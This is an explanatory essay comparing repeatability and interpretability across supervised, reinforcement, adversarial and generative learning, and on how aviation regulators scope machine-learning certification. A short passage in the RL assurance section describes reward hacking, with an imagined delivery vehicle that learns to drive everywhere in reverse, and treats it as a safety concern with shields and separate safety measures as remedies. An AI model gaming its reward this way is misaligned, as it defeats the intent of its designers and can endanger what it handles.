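# Determinism and interpretability in supervised learning, reinforcement learning, GANs and other generative models

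## Determinism, reproducibility and interpretability, and the kinds of training compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using data. Safety standards often cover only networks trained on examples with known answers. One argument for this limit is that these networks are repeatable and can be inspected, while networks that learn by trial and error or generate new text and images are neither repeatable nor open to inspection.

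"Repeatable" can describe a finished model, a single training run or a whole training method, and a system can be repeatable in one of these respects but far from repeatable in another.

### Three senses of repeatability

A trained model has output determinism if it always gives the same output for the same input. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, tested this for two well-known image classifiers on five machines, three with ordinary processors and two with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most neural-network arithmetic). The classifications were the same on all five machines, but the probabilities could differ slightly. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, one classifier gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 0.56762594 on an ordinary processor and 0.56761914 on a GPU.

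Repeatable training is a stricter requirement. The same code, data and seed must produce exactly the same trained model. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator and so fixes its random choices. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a test of this. The experimenters trained each model twice on the same hardware, computed a short digital fingerprint of all its parameters each time, and found that the fingerprints matched. To get this result, they had to load data in a single thread, seed the random changes to the images and switch off operations whose result depends on timing.

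Run-to-run stability means that training runs which differ only in their seed produce models that behave alike. It can be missing even when output determinism is present. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports six runs of one training procedure, each with a different seed. Five of the networks generalised to new cases, but the sixth stalled at 20–25% test accuracy. Each trained network is a fixed function, so when the sixth gets an input wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time it receives that input. The seed also determined which 300,000 training pairs each network received, so differences in the data may have contributed. But all six seeds succeeded when the experimenters presented the data in a different order, so the instability came at least partly from the training procedure.

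Which property matters depends on the purpose. An accident investigator who wants to replay a failure needs only output determinism. Someone checking that a company used the training data it declared needs repeatable training. Run-to-run stability matters most to a manufacturer who retrains a model every few months and wants last year's safety tests to still be informative about the new version.

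Determinism and reproducibility are defined differently across the literature. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, use "determinism" for getting the same result on the same machine and "reproducibility" for getting it bit for bit on different hardware, so both terms refer to exact repetition. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reproducibility means that others can trace the experiment, that the experimenters measured the variance, and that the conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed. The textbook warns that it does not mean bit-identical runs. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, avoid this conflict by dividing reproducibility into two kinds. A repeated experiment may give an identical outcome, or a different outcome that supports the same conclusion. Repeatable training is an example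 of the first kind, and run-to-run stability is close to the second.

### Explaining one output and explaining a model

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how a model reaches its outputs. Explaining one output achieves much less than explaining the whole model, but people often present explanations of single outputs as if they explained the whole model.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich explained single outputs with Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that contributed most to a classification. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, the heatmap for "cocker spaniel" sensibly covered the dog's head, but the heatmap for "Persian cat" covered some paws. Removing the paws from the picture raised the probability of "Persian cat" from about 0.5% to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with the paws having been evidence for a cat. The heatmaps were deterministic, so repeating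 the computation gave the same picture each time, but this repeatability did not make them explain any more.

Decision trees are the standard contrast to neural networks when the aim is to explain a whole model. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) explains that people consider such trees fairly interpretable because every question is directly about some feature of the input. A reader can check every path in a small tree. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses the term "intrinsic interpretability" for such models, in which the function itself exposes the factors behind each prediction. Ordinary neural networks mostly lack this property, although some specially built ones have it.

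Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for certifying machine learning, prefer to call networks "glass boxes" because an engineer can reproduce and analyse every numerical operation. They add that the operations interact in ways too complex for a person to grasp the decision process as a whole. Anyone who has the parameters of any network can therefore examine its individual operations, but will still have little understanding of how they work together.

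Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that judging a model's reliability requires a global understanding of it. In Scorzato's view, statistics alone cannot settle how a model will behave, because any estimate of error rests on assumptions about the model, and assumptions too complex to examine are hard to assess. One can dispute how much understanding is enough, but the argument concerns only supervised models, so the difficulty arises within the category that the defence treats as open to inspection.

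### What a feed-forward network computes

In a feed-forward network, information flows one way, from an input layer through any hidden layers to an output layer. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for aircraft systems. Each layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

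A unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 0.3 computes the sum 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. Because the sum is positive, the unit passes 0.3 to the next layer. The outputs of a whole layer are h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the biases and σ the activation function. The network is a chain of such layers. In an image classifier, the first layer's inputs are the pixel values. Early layers typically respond to edges and corners, and later ones to larger patterns such as a dog's eye or a car's wheel.

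*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes the processing as generally strictly deterministic, but notes that the learned models still vary because of differences in processing order and the limited accuracy of computer arithmetic during training.

### How each kind of model learns

Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce given answers on a fixed set of examples. The program starts with random weights, runs a small batch of examples through the network, and measures the error with a loss function, such as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g the gradient and η the step size. Training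 repeats this over many passes through the same data. Randomness comes from the initial weights and the order of the examples, and often from deliberate changes such as cropping images at random or switching off random units during a step.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions, without giving it correct answers to learn from. The network is a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. At each step, the policy uses the state of the environment to assign a probability to each available action. The program draws an action according to these probabilities, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. Training aims to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some methods adjust the weights so that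 actions that led to more reward than expected become more probable. Others train a network to estimate the future reward of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate, except for an occasional random action.

Those random actions are called exploration, and without them an agent might never come across a better strategy. They add a source of chance that supervised learning does not have, on top of the initial weights and any randomness in the environment. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, an RL agent's actions also change the data it receives later. One random action early in training can lead to different states, and so to different training data and a different policy.

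A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data, and can be trained in several quite different ways. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into, say, an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and gives the probability that it came from the real training set. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))), where x is a real image, and adjusting G to lower it. Training D is ordinary supervised classification with the labels "real" and "generated", except that half of the examples come from a network that keeps changing. The initial weights of both networks, the order of the real images and the numbers z drawn at each step are all random. The finished generator also needs new random numbers each time it is used.

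A variational autoencoder also has two networks, but they work towards one goal. An encoder reduces an image to a short list of means μ and spreads σ (here a number, not the activation function). For each entry, the program draws a random number ε from a bell curve and computes z = μ + σε, and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. The loss adds the error of the rebuilt image to a penalty that keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve. Because of this penalty, a user can later discard the encoder, draw z from the bell curve and decode it into a new image. Chance therefore enters training through the draws of ε, the initial weights and the data order, and it enters image generation through the draw of z.

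Diffusion models, which now make most generated images, learn to remove noise. For each training image x, the program picks a noise level at random, mixes in random noise ε to get ax + bε, where the noise level sets a and b, and has the network estimate ε. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and ε. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps. Some versions add fresh noise along the way, but in those that don't, the starting noise alone determines the image.

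Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main phase of training, the network reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on text cut into windows of 4,097 tokens, each of which yields 4,096 predictions with known answers. The initial weights and the data order are random here too. In their run, one random number generator chose which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplied the next document, and others shuffled the files within each source and the documents within each file.

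When a language model generates text, it outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and the program running it has to pick one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the two usual ways. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which is why a chatbot words its answer differently on a second try. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. Either way, the program appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

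### Categories that overlap

"Supervised" and "reinforcement" describe where a model's training signal comes from, while "generative" describes what the finished model produces. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) sorts learning problems by the information available to the algorithm, and lists generating samples alongside mapping inputs to labels and maximising reward. This is a reasonable way to organise a thesis, but it is a poor basis for a rule that must put each system in exactly one category.

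Diffusion models and language models both learn by predicting something whose true value the program already has, such as the noise it added or the next token in a document. Winter and colleagues call this self-supervised training, because the program extracts the labels automatically from the data, and they classify it as a variation of supervised learning. If supervised training makes a network repeatable, then the main training phase of a large language model should do so too.

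Current chatbots then go through two more training phases. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for them, which may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The resulting chatbot is a generative model trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, so it belongs to all three categories.

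GANs are one type of generative model, so a document that lists "GANs and generative models" as separate items names GANs twice. The word "adversarial" causes more confusion. In a GAN, it refers to the opposed goals of the generator and the discriminator. Adversarial examples are inputs, typically images, that a classifier gets wrong with very high confidence although a person cannot tell them from images it gets right. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) rightly cautions readers against mixing up GANs with adversarial AI, since the best-known adversarial examples involve supervised image classifiers.

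### Frozen models and their random inputs

A frozen model's parameters do not change once it is in use. Agogino and colleagues call this a static model and restrict their recommendations to such models. Much of the consistency that people credit to supervised learning comes from freezing. A supervised classifier that kept learning while in use could give a different answer to the same image a week later. Freezing prevents this drift in RL policies too.

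Every model described above, when frozen, is a fixed function y = f(x, z), where x is the user's input and z is all the random numbers that the program draws. For a plain classifier, z is empty. For a GAN or a variational autoencoder, z is the noise that the network turns into an image, and for a diffusion model it is the starting noise plus any that the program adds later. For a language model or an RL policy, z is the series of random draws used to pick tokens or actions. If the operator fixes z, usually by fixing the seed, the same x gives the same y. The operator of an image generator can therefore switch off variety in its output, but each prompt then gives only one picture.

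This holds exactly in mathematics but only nearly exactly on real computers. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) documents image generators whose output on GPUs depends on the batch containing the request, even when the seed is fixed. Such discrepancies have a mundane cause that lies outside the theory of learning.

### Why the order of additions changes the result

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Because results are rounded to fit, the order of additions and subtractions can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, a little over seven decimal ones, and near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8. In the first calculation, the computer therefore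 rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000 before subtracting. In the second, it subtracts first and then adds 1 to 0, which needs no rounding.

So the order of addition affects the result. The essay from Thinking Machines illustrates this with eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders, in the more precise 64-bit format, gave 102 different answers. All were within about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ of zero, but a bitwise comparison would flag nearly every one as a mismatch.

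A network does sums like this constantly, since every unit adds up its weighted inputs. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors and then combines the pieces. If it combines them in order of arrival, the result can change from one run to the next. Thinking Machines shows that this explains at most part of why language models give varying answers at temperature zero, though many people take it to be the reason. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time, and running a language model normally involves no operation that depends on arrival order. The order of addition does change with batch size, because the software divides up the work differently for one request than for many.

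Training is more exposed to rounding differences because some common routines for computing gradients add numbers in order of arrival. Each training step starts from the weights left by the last one, so a difference in the final digit carries forward and can grow. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that deep learning is sometimes extremely sensitive to such differences. The remedy is to fix the order of addition. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from China, as a case where the developers made the training software deterministic from end to end. The arithmetic is the same whether the gradient comes from a label, a reward or a discriminator, so rounding is no reason to treat supervised learning as a special case.

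A fixed order on one machine still does not guarantee the same result on another. Donaghy and colleagues note that some chips round once when they multiply and add while others round twice, and that some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same seed also produces three different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. Donaghy and colleagues had to write their own versions of all these operations so that somebody with a different machine could replay a step of their training and get the same bits. Their random number generator computes each value directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

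## Why safety standards and reliability research set reinforcement learning and generative models apart

In aviation, a regulator must accept the evidence for a new component before anyone may fly it. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from tracing code back to requirements that people wrote. Training sets the weights of a neural network, so they cannot be traced to requirements in the same way. Regulators and standards bodies have spent several years working out what evidence could replace this tracing, starting with supervised learning.

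### What the aviation documents cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as guidance for manufacturers until binding rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist a person who makes every decision, and systems that can act by themselves while a person oversees them and can override them. It treats supervised learning in depth, adds a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning (training on data without labels), and leaves reinforcement learning for the next update. The passage that sets out this order gives no reason for it.

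EASA also limits the use of machine learning according to how much harm an error could do. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would slightly reduce safety margins. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only at level C or below, because it says there is little operating experience with the new guidance and still no agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. The limit for unsupervised learning is level D, because the methods are even less mature. EASA gives the example that methods are lacking for bounding how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data.

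A frozen model that sorts engine readings into clusters is as deterministic as an image classifier, and often much easier to inspect, yet EASA sets a stricter ceiling for it. The ceiling depends on how well engineers know how to test each kind of model.

NASA's 2024 certification report has a narrower scope. Agogino and colleagues wrote it to help the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and it covers only frozen feed-forward networks that learned from labelled data before entering service. They exclude unsupervised learning and RL in one sentence, without explanation. The choice is easy to understand, though, because much of their framework depends on a labelled dataset, which an RL agent doesn't have. They divide the data into training, tuning and test sets, and use the test set to estimate the "generalisation gap", the difference between a model's performance on its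 training data and its performance in use.

Agogino and colleagues also expect operators to replace a frozen model from time to time with a new one trained on data from service. Run-to-run stability therefore matters even within this narrow scope.

The draft industry standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, because SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, is writing it jointly with EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation equipment. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, gives the scope of the first issue as non-adaptive, supervised machine learning up to level C. The committee set the level C limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It accepts only supervised offline learning because this rules out learning during operation and limits how developers can build the model into a larger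 system.

Ruling out learning during operation is a weak reason to exclude RL, because a developer can freeze an RL policy too. The slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and this description also fits a frozen policy.

In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to cover RL in a second issue, and a report on what the standard lacks for RL is due by 30 June 2027.

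EASA has started on binding rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. EASA intends it as a general framework that individual areas of aviation can adopt later. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend it to RL, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

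The concept paper has changed faster than the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comments until 12 August. It adds RL, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and automation that runs with a person at a distance or nobody present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned and unofficial summary of the opening chapters, it also covers large language models, with strict limits on how critical their task may be. According to the same summary, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within known bounds.

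RL did not become more deterministic between March 2024 and June 2026. EASA had always described its scope as a first step. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it grouped RL with large language models and knowledge-based AI as "emerging technologies".

### Objections to randomness and objections to missing evidence

These documents raise non-determinism as a concern about machine learning in general. The scope text of EUROCAE's working group distinguishes AI systems from other aircraft software by their "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". An FAA research plan describes AI and machine learning algorithms as evolving and non-deterministic. EASA's Issue 02 says that the "stochastic origin" and complexity of machine-learning models limit human understanding of them, and it treats the "black box" problem as common to the whole field. Excluding systems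 on these grounds would also exclude supervised networks, which all three bodies are working on ways to approve.

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024) come closest to the stronger claim in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, but only for RL. They support certifying RL and propose rules for it. They say that a supervised model learns directly from available data, so people can extrapolate its behaviour from that data, whereas an RL agent finds its actions by interacting with an environment, and those actions are "often unpredictable".

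In supervised learning, labels show in advance what a right answer looks like, whereas a reinforcement learning agent finds its own way of earning a reward, and engineers may not foresee what it will find. But a strategy that surprised its designers can still be repeatable. A chess program may play a move that no grandmaster expected and play the same move every time the position comes up. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a lack of foresight during development, which is a different problem from nondeterministic output.

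They also warn that retraining an RL model may redefine its weights instead of extending the model, which would make the result a new model that needs new certification. They present this as a contrast with other methods, but the contrast is weak because retraining a supervised network also changes its weights and can change its answers to individual inputs.

According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the interpretability of RL depends on the size of the problem. In small problems, an agent can keep a table with one entry for every combination of state and action, and can often find the exact best policy. Larger problems need an approximation, typically a neural network, and explainability falls as the method scales up. An engineer can read a table of two hundred entries from top to bottom, which nobody can do with the weights of an image classifier. The opacity therefore comes from the neural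 network, regardless of how it was trained.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, report Bragg and Habli's (2018) argument that traditional safety assurance assumes deterministic behaviour and so cannot cope with adaptive systems that use RL. The argument applies to policies that keep learning during operation, and freezing the policy removes that difficulty.

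None of these scope decisions cites repeatability as the reason for putting supervised learning first, and none singles out GANs. Where Issue 02 discusses generative AI specifically, it refers to large language models, which EASA classifies as hybrid AI and leaves for later issues.

### What changes when a component learns from rewards

The missing dataset, rather than determinism, explains a good part of why RL is treated separately. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a 2021 method from researchers at the University of York, shows what this means in practice. Developers use it to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Developers who find a requirement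 unmet go back to an earlier stage. The guidance is for supervised learning, and Imrie and colleagues adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL.

Imrie and colleagues left the scoping stage unchanged and changed little in training, but the requirements needed more thought. For a supervised object detector, an engineer can work out the consequences of a missed object or a false alarm and set acceptable rates for each. A single action by an RL agent is harder to judge. A left turn, for example, may begin a safe detour or lead to a collision, so they judge whole sequences of actions. As a result, the requirements for the policy largely coincide with those for the vehicle or machine it controls, and the more it controls, the greater the overlap.

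The data stage changes most. AMLAS sets four conditions for a dataset. It must be relevant to the place of use (for instance, the same camera model should supply the training pictures), accurately labelled, balanced, and complete enough to cover the operating conditions, such as night as well as day. An RL agent typically gets its experience from a simulator, and Imrie and colleagues carry the four conditions over to that:

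- Relevance means that the simulated sensor readings match those of the real system.
- Accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real-world dynamics.
- Balance means that training encourages the agent to explore, and to return to situations where it needs more practice.
- Completeness means that the simulated situations cover the operating environment.

AMLAS then produces datasets, whereas AMLAS-RL produces a training plan, an internal test plan for the developers and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they build the system. Like a held-out test set in supervised learning, this keeps developers from tuning their model to the test.

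Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle whose task is to reach a goal in a space with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. It must arrive before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep the probability of a collision to 10% at most. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. It gains reward for getting closer to the goal, loses reward for entering an unsafe zone, and loses far more for hitting the obstacle.

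After training, the developers ran 1,000 missions. The verifiers then ran another 500, plus 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle that described each moment by mission status, remaining energy and distances to the hazards. They estimated the probabilities of moving between these states from 5,000 further trials.

| Test | Reached the goal in time | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
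|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Probability model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails two of them when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the data stage. The targeted test was worth running, but the figures do not fully support this conclusion. With 1,000 missions, a measured success rate of 60.2% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could well be 58%. The 57.6% from 250 missions has a margin of about six points, so it does not establish a failure to reach 60% either. The requirement on unsafe zones is a limit for the vehicle, but the tests report averages, and an average of 16 steps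 is compatible with many missions that went over 20.

These uncertainties do not come from randomness in the policy. The developers used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which trains one feed-forward network to estimate future reward and another to choose actions. The second network gives a single pair of wheel speeds for each set of sensor readings. Training adds random exploration, but the finished policy can run without it. The outputs of the agent in the leading example of RL assurance can therefore be as deterministic as an image classifier's. Its results vary because the goal and the hazards are in new places on every mission.

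Some difficulties are specific to RL. An agent can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might be dangerous for its cargo. Because such an agent still earns a high reward, verifiers need separate measures of safety. The error log also has to record the steps that led to a failure. If the log shows which action caused the failure, engineers can add a "shield", software that replaces a dangerous action with one they know to be safe.

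### How many test runs a reliability claim needs

Output determinism makes testing easier, because a system with random output must be run many times on the same input to estimate how often it fails. Suppose such a system fails on a given input with probability p, independently on each run. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees n successes and this probability is below 0.05, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than p. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 4,740 runs if one fails. When there are no failures, the rule of three approximates the required number of runs as 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

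If the system has output determinism, one run shows what it will always output for that input. A manufacturer with 10,000 recorded runway images can check a deterministic classifier on all of them in 10,000 runs. A system with random output would need 30 million runs, at 3,000 per image. Determinism also lets an engineer replay the failed case and confirm that a repair worked.

The gap is often smaller than this. If the operator fixes the seed, one run shows how the system responds to an input with that seed. An RL policy that chooses among five actions also computes the probability of each, so a tester can read the probability of the dangerous one, say 0.0002, without repeated runs. This becomes impractical for long sequences. Five actions over twenty steps allow about 95 trillion sequences, so the tester has to go back to sampling.

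In use, however, nearly every input is new. A camera on an aircraft almost never records the same image twice, so passing tests on stored images is only statistical evidence about future ones. If a tester draws 3,000 new inputs at random from the conditions of use, runs each once and sees no failure, the failure rate under those conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For unseen inputs, a deterministic system needs as many test runs as a random one, because the calculation requires only that each trial fails with the same probability. It doesn't matter whether the randomness comes from the choice of input or from the model.

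Whether a system is deterministic affects what its failure rate means. If a deterministic classifier has a failure rate of 0.1%, one input in a thousand fails every time, and a second copy as a backup would not help because it would make the same mistake. In a random system, the same rate could mean that every input fails once in a thousand tries. A second attempt would then usually succeed, provided that the first failure is detected.

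RL is harder to test because its actions come in sequences. The 3,000 trials have to be independent, and successive steps of one mission are not, because each action affects what the agent meets next. The tester therefore has to count whole missions as trials. The same would be true of a supervised network that steers a vehicle, since its errors also affect what its camera sees next.

As the acceptable failure rate falls, testing any system soon requires more trials than anyone can run. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions of use. Confidence in the most critical components therefore has to come partly from something other than counting successes, and philosophers disagree about whether it requires understanding the model.

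### Whether judging reliability requires interpretability

Scorzato argues that any error estimate rests on assumptions about the model. The data cannot supply these assumptions, since infinitely many models fit the same observations but predict different values for the next one. Estimating a prediction's error therefore requires deciding which alternative models are plausible, then seeing how widely their predictions spread. Physicists can roughly agree on the alternatives to a theory because the theory has few assumptions and they can review them all. A deep network may have billions of parameters, and a slight change to any of them gives another candidate model. Scorzato concludes that for such networks the error estimate is hard even to define, let alone compute.

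In this argument, a model is interpretable to the extent that the assumptions needed to reproduce its behaviour are few and simple. Nobody has to follow the computation step by step. A physicist cannot follow the millions of operations in a simulation, but knows that a few equations determine the result and that the random numbers in the program make no important difference. Researchers have not found a simple set of rules that makes the outcome of training a deep network independent of the initial weights and other training details, so all those details must count among the assumptions.

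This connects interpretability with run-to-run stability. If all training runs produced networks that behaved alike, the initial weights would no longer be one of the assumptions, and the network would be more interpretable in Scorzato's sense. Getting a bit-identical network from one particular seed would not help, because the network's behavior would still depend on the seed. The outputs need not be deterministic, since Scorzato accepts a stable statistical distribution of outputs.

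One objection is that the simplicity of a description depends on the language used. For a network that tells cats from dogs, one could define a quantity from 0 to 1 for how dog-like the network finds a picture. The whole model could then be described as answering "dog" when this quantity is above one half. Scorzato replies that nobody can measure the quantity by looking at the picture. Adversarial examples can move it from nearly 0 to nearly 1 through changes that no person can see. The description is short only because the definition of the quantity contains the complexity. Scorzato leaves open that someone may still find a simpler description that uses only measurable quantities.

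Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, rejects the demand to look inside an algorithm. Under Durán's view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. Durán sorts the grounds for calling an algorithm reliable, or "reliability indicators", into three types. Some concern technical performance, such as validation against independent data or a history of successful use. Others concern the link to established science, including the knowledge of the experts who built the system. The rest are social, such as debate and the replication of results by other researchers. People trust microscopes on similar grounds, because instrument makers apply the laws of optics, users are trained, and other scientists check what they report.

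Durán's main example shows that this is a stricter test than accuracy. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported a score of about 0.95 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. When they retrained the network with randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán still argues that no one should believe its classifications. Whether a person counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects that to the distance between the eyes. Showing which facial features the network used would not supply that connection.

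Defenders of transparency can reply, as Durán mentions in a footnote, that an explanation showing which features the network relied on could give an expert grounds for rejecting it. Durán also admits that the theory does not yet settle which indicators matter most or what to do when they conflict.

Scorzato and Durán agree that a good test score is not enough, but they disagree about whether people can set safe limits on a model's use without knowing what it has learned to respond to. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán takes this to show that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place. The case also supports Scorzato's view, because people discovered the system's limits by using it beyond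 them, which would not be an acceptable way to find the limits of an aircraft component.

Taken strictly, though, Scorzato's requirement would keep every deep network, including the supervised ones that EASA is prepared to accept, out of any task where nobody can independently check the output. EASA's approach is closer to Durán's. It requires explanations suited to pilots, engineers and investigators, but much of the evidence it asks for concerns the data, the training process and the tests. It also has separate measures for the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain how a network works.

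On Durán's account, there is a reasonable case for holding RL back, because it has fewer of these indicators in aviation, with less operating experience and fewer agreed validation methods. EASA gave the same kind of reason for its limit on supervised learning. Such a reason weakens as methods such as AMLAS-RL mature and operators gain experience, whereas an inherent lack of determinism would remain.

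## What the mathematics of training predicts

Any inherent tendency for reinforcement learning and GANs to be less repeatable than supervised learning should appear in the equations that define each kind of training. These equations affect run-to-run stability because they determine whether small differences between two training runs shrink or grow. They have little bearing on output determinism, which depends on how people run the finished model, or on repeatable training, which requires only that engineers fix the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic.

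### Supervised learning as descent on a fixed landscape

A supervised training set contains N inputs xᵢ with known answers yᵢ. Training tries to minimise the average loss

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output for the input xᵢ and ℓ measures how far that output is from yᵢ. The examples do not depend on θ, so a bad network and a good one face exactly the same data. The loss is therefore like a fixed landscape, in which the weights give the position and the loss gives the height. The gradient g points uphill, and each training step goes the other way.

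*Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves why a small enough step lowers the loss. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than K times the distance moved, so that K limits how sharply the landscape curves. Then

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − Kη/2)‖g‖²,

where η is the step size and ‖g‖ the length of the gradient. If η is below 2/K, the bracket is positive and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/K.

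A model with one weight θ and the loss 5θ² has the gradient 10θ, so K is 10. Starting from θ = 1, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches the minimum at 0 in one step. A step size of 0.15 overshoots to −0.5, but the loss still falls from 5 to 1.25. With a step size of 0.25, the weight moves to −1.5 and the loss rises to 11.25.

In practice, the program computes the gradient from a small batch of examples, so each step follows a noisy estimate and may raise the loss. The guarantee is therefore weaker. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) shows that if the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, the expected length of the gradient cannot stay far from zero. Training therefore keeps reaching points where the loss surface is nearly flat, though these need not be the lowest points.

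Real networks depart from this theory even without noise. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.01, using all the examples in every step. The curvature rose until, at around step 2,900, it passed 2/η, which is 200 here. The weights began to swing and the loss went up, as the theory predicts. But training did not break down, because the swings pushed the weights into a region with less curvature, where the swings died away and the cycle began again. The loss kept rising for short periods but fell over the long run. Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, along which the loss falls steadily. Their derivation is informal, but the equation accurately predicted the long-run course of training for several kinds of network.

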